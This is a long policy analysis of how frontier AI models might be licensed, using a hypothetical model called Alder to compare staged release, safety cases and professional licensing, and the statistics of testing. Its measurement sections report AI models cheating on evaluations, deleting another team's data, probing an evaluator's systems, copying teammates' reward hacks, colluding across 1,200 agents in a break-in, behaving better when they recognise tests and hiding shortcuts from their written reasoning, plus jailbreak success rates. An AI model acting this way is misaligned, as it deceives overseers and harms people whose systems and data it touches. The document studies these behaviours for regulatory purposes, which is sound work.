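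By its own account, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not even draft guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority it would need to put these ideas into practice. The law firm Covington (2026) thinks formal guidance could be several steps away. By November the agency had received more than 500 comments, which offered competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

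UpDoc, the closest thing to an approved medical chatbot in America, shows how much a developer has to narrow its product. The app talks to patients about their insulin. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* limits it to adults with type 2 diabetes and to instructions based on a treatment plan that their healthcare provider has specified. It went through the 510(k) pathway. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that this pathway requires a device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Its developer calls it the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models, but in September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of the more than 1,500 AI devices the FDA had authorised was generative. According to the law firm Steptoe, a fixed algorithm calculates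 the dose and the language model only handles the conversation, which probably reconciles the two statements. In Europe, Prof. Valmed, a German chatbot that supports doctors' decisions, obtained certification as a medical device in 2025, again for a stated purpose.

Approval by use therefore answers the objection by restoring a specific indication. A company could seek a licence for a product that uses Alder to summarise hospital discharge notes, and a regulator could test that use properly. But a developer can avoid review by claiming less. Patients can get an insulin dose from UpDoc's reviewed algorithm, but they can also ask Alder and get an answer that hasn't been reviewed. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative tools now on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with companies limiting themselves to administrative work and other features that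 don't trigger device rules.

A law could close some of this gap by basing its requirements on how people use a model. It might require approval once a developer's records show that many users rely on a chatbot for dosing, regardless of how it is advertised. Alternatively, it could require developers to make unlicensed models refuse such questions, but that would also cut off people who have no doctor to ask and would have received a good answer.

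### Widen the release in stages

Drug trials expose a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands. Staged release does the same with users. OpenAI tried a version in 2019, when it published successively larger versions of its model GPT-2 over nine months while watching for misuse, and GPT-5.6 began with a limited preview in 2026. Staging becomes a form of licensing when the rules for moving up are fixed in advance and a regulator can hold the model where it is. For Alder they might be:

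| Stage | Users | Rule for entering | Rule for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 vetted testers | Alder passes hazard tests; the developer shows it can shut off access within an hour | Any confirmed, substantial help with a listed hazard |
| 2 | 20,000 staff at organisations that agree to logging | Four weeks at stage 1, with serious faults fixed and retested | One severe incident, or harmful errors in over 1 in 1,000 sampled conversations |
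| 3 | 1 million people drawn at random from a waiting list | Eight weeks at stage 2 without a stop | The same error rate in any age group or major language, or severe incidents above 1 in 10,000 users a month |
| 4 | Everyone | Twelve weeks at stage 3 without a stop | The regulator can return Alder to an earlier stage |

This route deals with the unknown uses by observing them. During stage 2, the developer would sample conversations, find out what people were using Alder for, and test those uses before stage 3. The draw is random because people who rush to try a new model are unlikely to resemble everyone else.

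The FDA's discussion paper has a similar progression for medical devices. According to Innolitics, a maker could start by running the device on past patients' data, then run it alongside real care with its answers hidden from staff, a method called shadow deployment. The maker could next test it with trained actors posing as patients, then have clinicians judge its work on real cases, and finally run a study that follows patients forward in time. Not every device would need to go that far. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency is also asking whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring later. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) doubts that it will, since the FDA's device centre has offered that trade before and been reluctant to make it.

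A related American pilot, TEMPO, goes further by exempting some digital health companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. TEMPO is closer to an early trial stage with no approval decision at the end than to a full sequence of trials.

Small stages miss rare harms. If none of the 20,000 users at stage 2 has a severe incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,700, by the usual 95% calculation. Among 50 million users, that would be 7,500 people. Early stages also miss the most worrying users, because a criminal has good reason to behave well in a logged trial or wait for stage 4. Some harms, such as convincing fraud on a large scale, may appear only when very many people have the model.

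The stages in the table take 24 weeks, and critics of an FDA for AI point out that models "often come and go in just 10-15 months". Shorter stages would take up less of that time but find fewer problems. For open-weight models, all the stages have to be finished before the developer publishes the weights, because the developer can't return to an earlier stage afterwards.

### Require a safety case for a stated setting

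A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Britain has required one for offshore oil installations since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded and killed 167 people. The operator writes the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

For Alder, the developer might claim that the model will not enable an amateur to carry out a major cyberattack as long as the developer hosts it with filters and monitoring switched on. It would then split the claim into parts that evidence can support:

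- Without its filters, Alder gives amateurs only limited help, which an uplift study could measure.
- The filters block nearly all requests for that help, including disguised ones.
- Monitoring catches people who keep trying before they can assemble a full attack.
- Nobody can copy the weights and run Alder without these protections.

If outside testers broke the filters, everyone could see which part of the argument had failed and whether the other parts were strong enough without it. Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that controls around it would prevent the harm, that the model is trustworthy despite being able to cause it, or that credible AI advisers judge the model safe. Developers will find the first argument harder to make as models improve, and evidence for the other three is much harder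 to produce than evidence for the first.

*Certified Safe* proposes something similar but gives the regulator more work. The regulator would list specific requirements for release while the developer was still training the model, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. A successful applicant would get a document setting out the legal conditions of deployment. The paper lists writing a complete set of requirements as one of the main unsolved problems, which is a narrower form of the missing-indication objection.

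Making the setting part of the licence helps with open-ended use, because Alder's developer would need a new argument if it later wanted to publish the weights or let the model run hacking tools. But the argument is only manageable if the setting or the harm is narrow. Showing that Alder is safe for anyone to use for anything would require evidence about every use, which is no easier than the original problem.

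The people writing a safety case also tend to believe the conclusion before they start. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that people widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", which had undermined its safety case. An AI developer with a launch date would also be tempted to assume its model is safe, so a regulator would need staff who could build the opposing argument.

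### License the model like a professional

Medical boards examine a sample of a new doctor's knowledge rather than testing her on every patient she will meet. They also make her practise under supervision and limit what she may do. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes treating clinical AI the same way. Trang (2025) reports in *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* that the developer would get a licence for the base model and the licensing authority would specify the model's scope of practice.

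Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a licensing process in which a model would first take an examination in defined competencies, then work under supervision in accredited health systems, in a kind of residency. Its licence would list the functions it could perform, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital could grant it fewer privileges than the licence allowed, or switch it off. The model would take updated tests every year, and a board could investigate complaints, demand changes or revoke the licence. For riskier functions or under a restricted licence, the supervising clinician and institution would be liable for harm. The developer would become liable as the model worked more independently.

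This route is attractive because it treats the model as general and tries to test for general competence. The examination samples some of the uses in the earlier sum, and the licensing board infers how the model will do on the rest. With doctors, the board can also rely on teachers having watched them for years, and someone who can manage heart failure will almost certainly notice that a prescription for a thousand tablets a day is a mistake. A model's skill at one task is a less reliable sign of its skill at another. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, writes that passing a board-style exam is "no longer a meaningful benchmark", because a model can excel at test questions and still invent facts, flatter users or answer unpredictably in practice.

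Licensing would then depend mostly on the supervised period, where the analogy with doctors is also weaker. A doctor with a dangerous habit harms her own patients, whereas a licensed model could repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. A doctor who loses her licence also loses her livelihood, but a board would have to discipline the AI developer, for which one clinical licence might be a small part of the business.

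The FDA's discussion paper adopts the idea, calling it a "competency-based approach", but would apply it to the finished device. Innolitics lists ten elements that the agency might test, including clinical knowledge, recognising emergencies and performance across groups of patients. Another is whether the device stays within its scope when a user tries to manipulate it or a long conversation drifts off topic, though refusing too much would also count as a failure.

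Examiners need a pass mark as well as questions. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes two possible comparators, a panel of qualified clinicians and the median clinician in practice. The choice matters because the comparator would play the role that placebo played for suzetrigine. The median clinician is a sensible standard for a patient who would otherwise see one. But many people who consult a chatbot would otherwise search the web or do nothing, and a product could improve on that while falling well short of a clinician. Lenz's more basic complaint is that the FDA does not explain how makers should derive acceptance criteria for devices whose answers vary. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's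 job.

Utah has already let software do one part of that job. Under a state programme that relaxes rules for experiments, it allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions without a doctor's sign-off. Bressman supports licensing but thinks this is the wrong way to do it. No national body has set the required competencies, the FDA had not commented publicly by April 2026, and he sees companies defining their own benchmarks and promising to study performance later. Penn LDI reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter also favour licensing, particularly for systems that plan and act without human supervision.

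People who want fewer restrictions can also use this analogy. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a think tank's template for state laws, presents supervised practice as medicine's proven method. But it requires a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts an AI's scope of practice. Medical boards normally have the opposite default, and practitioners must earn each extension of scope.

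A professional licence would cover more of Alder's uses than device approval, because one scope of practice can include many related tasks. But it would cover only work that belongs to a profession. Medicine and law have examining bodies and agreed standards of practice, but people also use chatbots for companionship, casual advice and holiday planning, which have no examining body.

### Alder's five possible licences

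The endpoints below are simplified, but each is specific enough for a developer to fail.

| Route | Claim | Population | Endpoint | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe hazards only | Alder gives no substantial help with making a biological weapon | Volunteers with basic biology training, standing in for attackers | Difference in harmless proxy tasks completed with Alder and with web search alone | Hazards missing from the list, ordinary harms and any finding of benefit |
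| Approval by use | A product built on Alder summarises discharge notes as safely as junior doctors do | Adult inpatients at hospitals using the product | Share of summaries with a dangerous omission | Every use without a declared purpose |
| Staged release | Severe incidents stay below 1 in 10,000 users a month | A random sample of the waiting list | Confirmed severe incidents during stage 3 | Rarer harms, attackers who wait and effects of mass use |
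| Safety case | Hosted with its protections on, Alder does not enable amateurs to carry out a major cyberattack | Amateurs with ordinary accounts | Whether every necessary step in the argument survives independent attack | Wrong assumptions, other harms and any other setting |
| Professional licence | Alder handles repeat prescriptions as safely as the median doctor | Adults with stable long-term conditions | Harmful errors during supervised practice | Work outside its scope and fields with no profession |

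A regulator could combine several of these approaches by requiring a hazard licence for Alder itself, with a safety case as the application and staged release as a condition, and leaving the hospital product to the medical regulator. That would cover the worst harms and some of the most consequential uses. But a person who asked Alder whether to leave a job or stop taking a medicine would still depend mostly on how well the developer had trained it. The only outside check would be the monitoring during the staged release.

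## What the tests must measure and how reliable they are

Each of Alder's five possible licences depends on numbers that somebody has to measure. To complete the sum N, a regulator would need to know how often people put a model to each use, and how much benefit and harm followed. Nobody can measure the worst harms directly, since they have not happened yet, so testers break harm into parts. For people who deliberately misuse a model, a rough breakdown is

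misuse harm = A × s × U × D

A is the number of people who try, and s is the chance that they get past the model's safeguards. U is how much the model then raises their chance of success, compared with the tools they already had, and D is the damage when they succeed. A model can also do harm when its user means none, for instance by deleting files that someone else needed. That harm is roughly

misbehaviour harm = T × m × d

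where T is the number of tasks people give the model, m the share in which it misbehaves, and d the average damage.

A regulator would therefore want to estimate six quantities: the model's dangerous capabilities (which limit both U and d); its tendency to misbehave (m); the strength of its safeguards (s); the added risk over existing tools (U); exposure, meaning who uses the model and how (A and T); and benefit. Researchers have ways to measure all six, but some of these methods are much better than others.

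### Dangerous capability

To measure hacking ability, testers usually ask a model to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system that it should only be able to reach by breaking in. This gives a regulator a clear pass or fail, but a model can also get the string without doing the hacking. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 such tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. Without those passes, the average fell to 26.1%, and cheating had inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%,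 but four models cheated more after a warning than without one.

A regulator that relied on the raw scores alone would overrate these models and might refuse to license one without good reason. The remedy is to read the transcripts, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) warns that this extra work delays reliable results, and that evaluators under pressure to keep up with releases may not have time for it.

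The usual test for biology is an exam. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about troubleshooting virus experiments, a skill people normally learn in the laboratory. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. These scores do not show whether a beginner using the model could do the laboratory work.

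### Added risk over existing tools

An uplift study tests this by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model and comparing their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports such a trial in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted harmless tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models, and the other half had only the internet. The researchers registered the design in advance, and the main outcome was whether participants completed the core steps of the workflow. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed them, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%).

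The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and in cell culture 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that the models of 2025 gave dangerous help. It is compatible with a model that slightly hinders beginners and with one that more than doubles their success rate, and a regulator would want to treat those two models very differently.

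The result also depends on the endpoint, as it did for suzetrigine. In a small trial that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Writing a plan is much quicker to test than laboratory work, but it doesn't test manual skill, which seems to be where most of the novices in the other trial failed. That laboratory trial took so long that developers had released several newer models by the time its results appeared in February 2026, so a regulator would have had to extrapolate from an old model to a new one.

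Uplift also depends on the baseline. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the previous model, a regulator might reasonably call each increase small, but after five releases the chance would be about 2.5 times the original (1.2^5). A licensing body would therefore need a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year. A developer could fairly object that refusing its model a license does little good if attackers can already get nearly the same help from an open-weight model.

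### Tendency to misbehave

The best public data on misbehaviour concern cheating, which is easier to provoke in a test than an attack on the model's own developer. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools, cheated to complete ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, the user asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store, and the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

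| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Results vary as much within a company as between companies. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which is a good reason not to rely on licensing only the developer. The small differences near the top are less reliable. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a regulator could safely tell it apart from Grok 4.7 but perhaps not from Neon.

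Cheating rates also depend on the task. AISI found that every model it checked tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks training methods matter more. If so, a regulator can't infer a model's behaviour from its compute or test scores and has to measure it separately.

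### Strength of safeguards

Safeguard tests measure how often people can get a model to give help it should refuse. In Gray Swan's benchmarks for chemical weapons, the chance of success in one attempt was 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9% and 6.2%. Gray Swan also runs public contests with prizes. In the one that ended on 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8%. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant.

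A low rate per attempt is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − s)^k

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass one half after 24 attempts at Astra's 2.9% success rate, and after 231 at 0.3%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure and some are far better than others. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 contestants succeeded even once. The average success rate is therefore higher than a typical person's and lower than that of the best attackers, who should be a regulator's main concern.

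If the developer hosts the model and suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, an attacker may never get 231 attempts. If the weights are open, the attacker can try indefinitely or train the refusals away, and s is of very little use to a regulator. It is hard to tell from contests whether safeguards are improving overall. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, at a contest run with AISI, but the models and the forbidden behaviours were different.

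### Exposure and benefit

Developers know more about exposure than anyone else, though only after release. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) used automatic classifiers to sort more than a million conversations by topic without a person reading them. By mid-2025, about 700 million people were sending about 18 billion messages a week, and over 70% of messages were unrelated to work. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

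A regulator deciding whether to allow ChatGPT in 2022 could not have had these figures. The old figures are a reasonable forecast for a successor model, except for uses that the new model makes possible. The figures provide little information about A, because people planning an attack try to make their conversations look ordinary.

Benefit is the only quantity that researchers can test much as they would test a drug. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. Some could consult one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever source they liked. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Users left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from the model's answer.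 The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, a regulator that had tested only the models, without users, would have approved them for a benefit that users weren't getting.

Self-reports cannot replace such trials. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave 16 experienced developers 246 programming tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, which made the comparison unreliable. Their reluctance may be evidence that the tools help, but it also suggests that control groups will be harder to recruit as people come to depend on AI.

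### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a tester runs n trials of a model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, by what statisticians call the rule of three. Drug regulators accept that much uncertainty partly because the number of people taking a new drug grows slowly and doctors watch for side effects. If 100,000 people took the drug in its first year, at most about 100 would have the side effect, and some of their doctors would report it.

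A chatbot can reach far more people at once. OpenAI says it has 1.2 billion weekly users ("DevDay 2026 Recap", September 2026). If each makes ten requests a week, which is probably too low given the message counts of 2025, the total is 12 billion. A failure rate of one in a million would then mean 12,000 failures a week. A rate of 1 in 1,000, the lowest that a 3,000-person trial with no failures can rule out, would mean 12 million. Twelve thousand failures a week would be a nuisance if the chatbot gave wrong opening times, but a catastrophe if it encouraged people to harm themselves.

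To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million clean trials. No drug company could recruit that many patients, but an AI developer can run 3 million short prompts. This is a real advantage over drug testing. The difficulty is that people cannot read 3 million answers, so another model has to grade them. If the grader misses a share f of the failures, the bound rises to

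3 / (n × (1 − f))

and a grader that misses half of them doubles the number of trials needed. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would also produce 3,000 false alarms, and a person would have to check each one before the developer could call the record clean.

### When trials are not independent or representative

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and resemble future use. Tests of AI models often meet neither condition.

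Patients in a trial have different bodies, so one patient's reaction reveals only a little about the next. Copies of a model have the same weights, and a prompt that makes one copy fail will often make the others fail too. Running the same scenario many times therefore adds less evidence than it seems to. If testers run each scenario k times and the results within a scenario have correlation r, the number of trials is worth only

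n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. Thirty scenarios run 100 times each make 3,000 trials. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 59, and a clean record would put the upper bound near 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000. Gray Swan's test has the same limit. A model that never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to about 12% of other scenarios like them, however often Gray Swan repeated each one.

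Agents that work together can also pass failures to one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had succeeded, 94% of the teammates who saw it cheated as well, and labelling it as rejected did little to stop them from copying it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A regulator that tested these agents one at a time would have missed most of the cheating.

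The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how extensive linked failures can be. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Because the agents shared information, they were statistically much closer to one trial than to 1,200 independent ones.

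Attackers undermine the assumption that tests resemble future use. The rule of three assumes that requests are random draws, but an attacker searches for the request that fails. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets past a safeguard. A test of three million random prompts would almost certainly miss it. Once somebody finds it and posts it online, thousands of people can use it the same afternoon, and the one-in-a-billion rate doesn't apply to them. Safeguard tests therefore use skilled people who are paid to attack the model. Their results help a regulator estimate how much effort it takes to break the safeguard, which is more useful here than a failure rate.

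New uses cause a similar problem without any ill intent. Let w be the share of requests that are unlike anything in the test. The overall failure rate is then

p = (1 − w) × p_old + w × p_new

and the test puts a limit only on p_old. If 1% of requests are new in kind and the model fails on 1 in 1,000 of those, they alone add one failure in 100,000 requests. Across 12 billion requests that is 120,000 failures a week, ten times the number from a tested rate of one in a million.

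### Four ways a test can mislead

Even a large, well-sampled test can measure the wrong thing. *Certified Safe* lists the need for reliable experiments for each licensing requirement as one of the main obstacles to approval.

A capability test shows only what a model managed with the prompts, tools and time the testers gave it, so it may understate what the model can do. In early 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their best model solved 29% of the exercises they tried from InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking problems at about high-school level. By the end of that year, the research group Palisade had reached 95% with a simple setup that let a model plan, use ordinary tools and make several attempts. Newer models account for part of the gain, but Palisade concluded that earlier testers had also underestimated what models could do. Customers will keep improving their tools after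 a licence is granted, so a score just under a threshold should not reassure anyone. Developers do take the problem seriously. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has separate sections on drawing out the model's full ability in hacking and in manipulation.

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts into evaluations and real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. There is also evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to avoid covert rule-breaking, and the rate of such behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that the model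 broke rules less often when its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and that this awareness was part of the cause. The true improvement was therefore probably smaller than the measured one.

One defence is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts, for plans to cheat or remarks about being tested. But training can change what a model writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which a tester who read only the reasoning would have recorded as a large improvement. However, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not prove that the penalty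 had removed the behaviour. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

Leaving the reasoning alone during training may not be enough. In small experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model for admitting in its final answer that it had cheated also removed the admission from its reasoning. A forum post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, describes errors like Google's at Anthropic and warns that later models could inherit the habit from earlier ones. AISI's models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and when AISI asked them afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. A regulator that planned to rely on written reasoning would therefore need to know how the developer had trained the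 model, which it could not learn by testing the finished product.

Answers to the test may already be in the model's training data. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, after finding that every frontier model it tried could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem for some tasks. An agent with internet access can also look answers up during the test. The US standards agency NIST calls this "solution contamination" and found cases in its own past evaluations. The obvious protection is to keep questions private, as Gray Swan does with its benchmark. A regulator that uses a standing bank of questions, as in China's system, has to keep renewing them.

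Leaked questions make a model look more capable than it is in a test of dangerous knowledge, so the error favours refusing a licence. In a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests or behaves well, they make it look safer than it is, because it has learned how to respond to those particular questions. Leaks therefore weaken the evidence for granting a licence more than the evidence for refusing one.

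Finally, testers can look only for harms that somebody has thought of, and the lists in use differ. Gray Swan counts chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control as catastrophic risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers hacking, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. A model could pass every test based on one list without being tested for half the risks on the other. Before July 2026, it is not obvious that a tester using either list would have checked whether a thousand isolated agents could find one another and organise.

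### Risks without known probabilities

Carpenter and Ezell draw on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described a form of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. A terrorist group using a chatbot to make a pathogen is one such event. A laboratory trial can estimate U, but nobody has a defensible figure for how many groups will try. Carpenter and Ezell think AI involves a good deal of both Knight's uncertainty and the deeper "radical uncertainty" described by John Kay and Mervyn King, in which people cannot even list the events.

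Doctors know roughly how often liver damage from drugs leads to a transplant or death, and cancer medicine has a subfield devoted to its drugs' effects on the heart. AI has no comparable knowledge of how often substantial help from a model leads to deaths, so a regulator can measure the early steps toward harm far better than the later ones.

Carpenter and Ezell reject as naive a rule that would refuse any model for which somebody can imagine a disaster. They argue that testers can imagine the end of the world for almost any model, and that a fair assessment would have to include how people would respond. But a rule that counted only risks with known probabilities would give no weight to the harms that most worry advocates of licensing. A regulator would have to set limits on what it can measure, such as U, and admit that those limits rest on judgement.

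### What each quantity can justify

Evidence for refusing a model is easier to get than evidence for approving one. A single run in which a model does something dangerous shows that it can, as long as someone has checked that the result is genuine, but no number of runs without dangerous behavior shows that the model is incapable of it. Drug regulators have the same problem, but their trials are much closer to ordinary use than tests of AI models are.

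| Quantity | Support for refusal | Support for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Yes, once someone has ruled out cheating and leaked answers | Only if strong testing leaves the model well short of the danger |
| Tendency to misbehave | Yes, at least for work without supervision | Not yet, because models may recognise tests |
| Strength of safeguards | Yes, if breaks are cheap and the help is serious | Partly, for hosted models with monitoring |
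| Added risk over existing tools | Yes, if a good trial finds a large effect | Not from trials of the present size |
| Exposure | Not alone | Not alone |
| Benefit | Yes, for a stated use | Yes, for a stated use |

The strongest case for approving a model is that it lacks dangerous capabilities. If skilled testers with good tools and plenty of time cannot get it anywhere near completing a dangerous task, its safeguards and honesty matter much less for that hazard. Developers can make this argument for most small models, but it is becoming harder to make for frontier models, which can already do many of the listed tasks. For those models, developers have to rely on safeguards and good behaviour, and passing tests of these is weaker evidence of safety.

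Larger uplift trials would give more precise estimates. With 1,500 novices instead of 153, the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 would shrink to roughly 1.1 to 1.7 if the estimate stayed the same, and a regulator could then rule out a doubling. Such a trial would be expensive and might take longer than the model stays on sale, so it makes more sense for regulators to fund one trial for a whole generation of models than to demand one from every applicant.

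Exposure is the quantity a regulator knows least about before release, but it is also the easiest to control. The regulator cannot predict how 50 million people will use Alder, but it can limit the first stage to 500 users. If each made ten requests a week and a failure the tests didn't cover occurred in one request in 1,000, there would be about five failures a week, few enough for people to investigate every one.

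## Who would test, and how approval would be decided

Somebody has to decide whether even 500 people may use Alder, and tests will rarely settle whether a model is dangerous. The regulator therefore needs a rule for deciding when it is in doubt. Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous, B the benefit of releasing a safe model, and H the harm of releasing a dangerous one. Release does more good than harm on average when

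(1 − q) × B > q × H

which is the same as

q < B / (B + H)

If B and H were equal, the regulator should approve any model that was more likely to be safe than dangerous. If H is 1,000 times B, the regulator should approve a model only if q is below 1 in 1,001, or just under 0.1%. Here q is the regulator's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous, not the share of requests that go wrong.

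### How much testing is enough

Suppose the regulator starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that Alder is dangerous, and has a test that catches nine dangerous models in ten and never fails a safe one. If Alder passes, q falls to

0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%

which is still about five times too high. Passing another test of the same quality would bring it down to about 0.05%, but only if the two tests miss dangerous models independently. A model that got through because it recognised the test would probably get through again. Two testers with different methods are therefore worth much more than one tester who repeats the work.

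Testers can estimate q, with difficulty, but they have no special authority on how B compares with H. A regulator who thought the harm was only 100 times the benefit could approve a model with q just under 1%. Two honest regulators could therefore read the same results and reach opposite decisions. Weighing faster medical research against a small chance of catastrophe is a political judgement, which is a good reason to leave it to a publicly accountable official and have other people run the tests.

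The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, states nearly the same rule. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The bill gives no figure for either. It disregards risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is itself a foundation model. A developer therefore probably could not defend its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same help.

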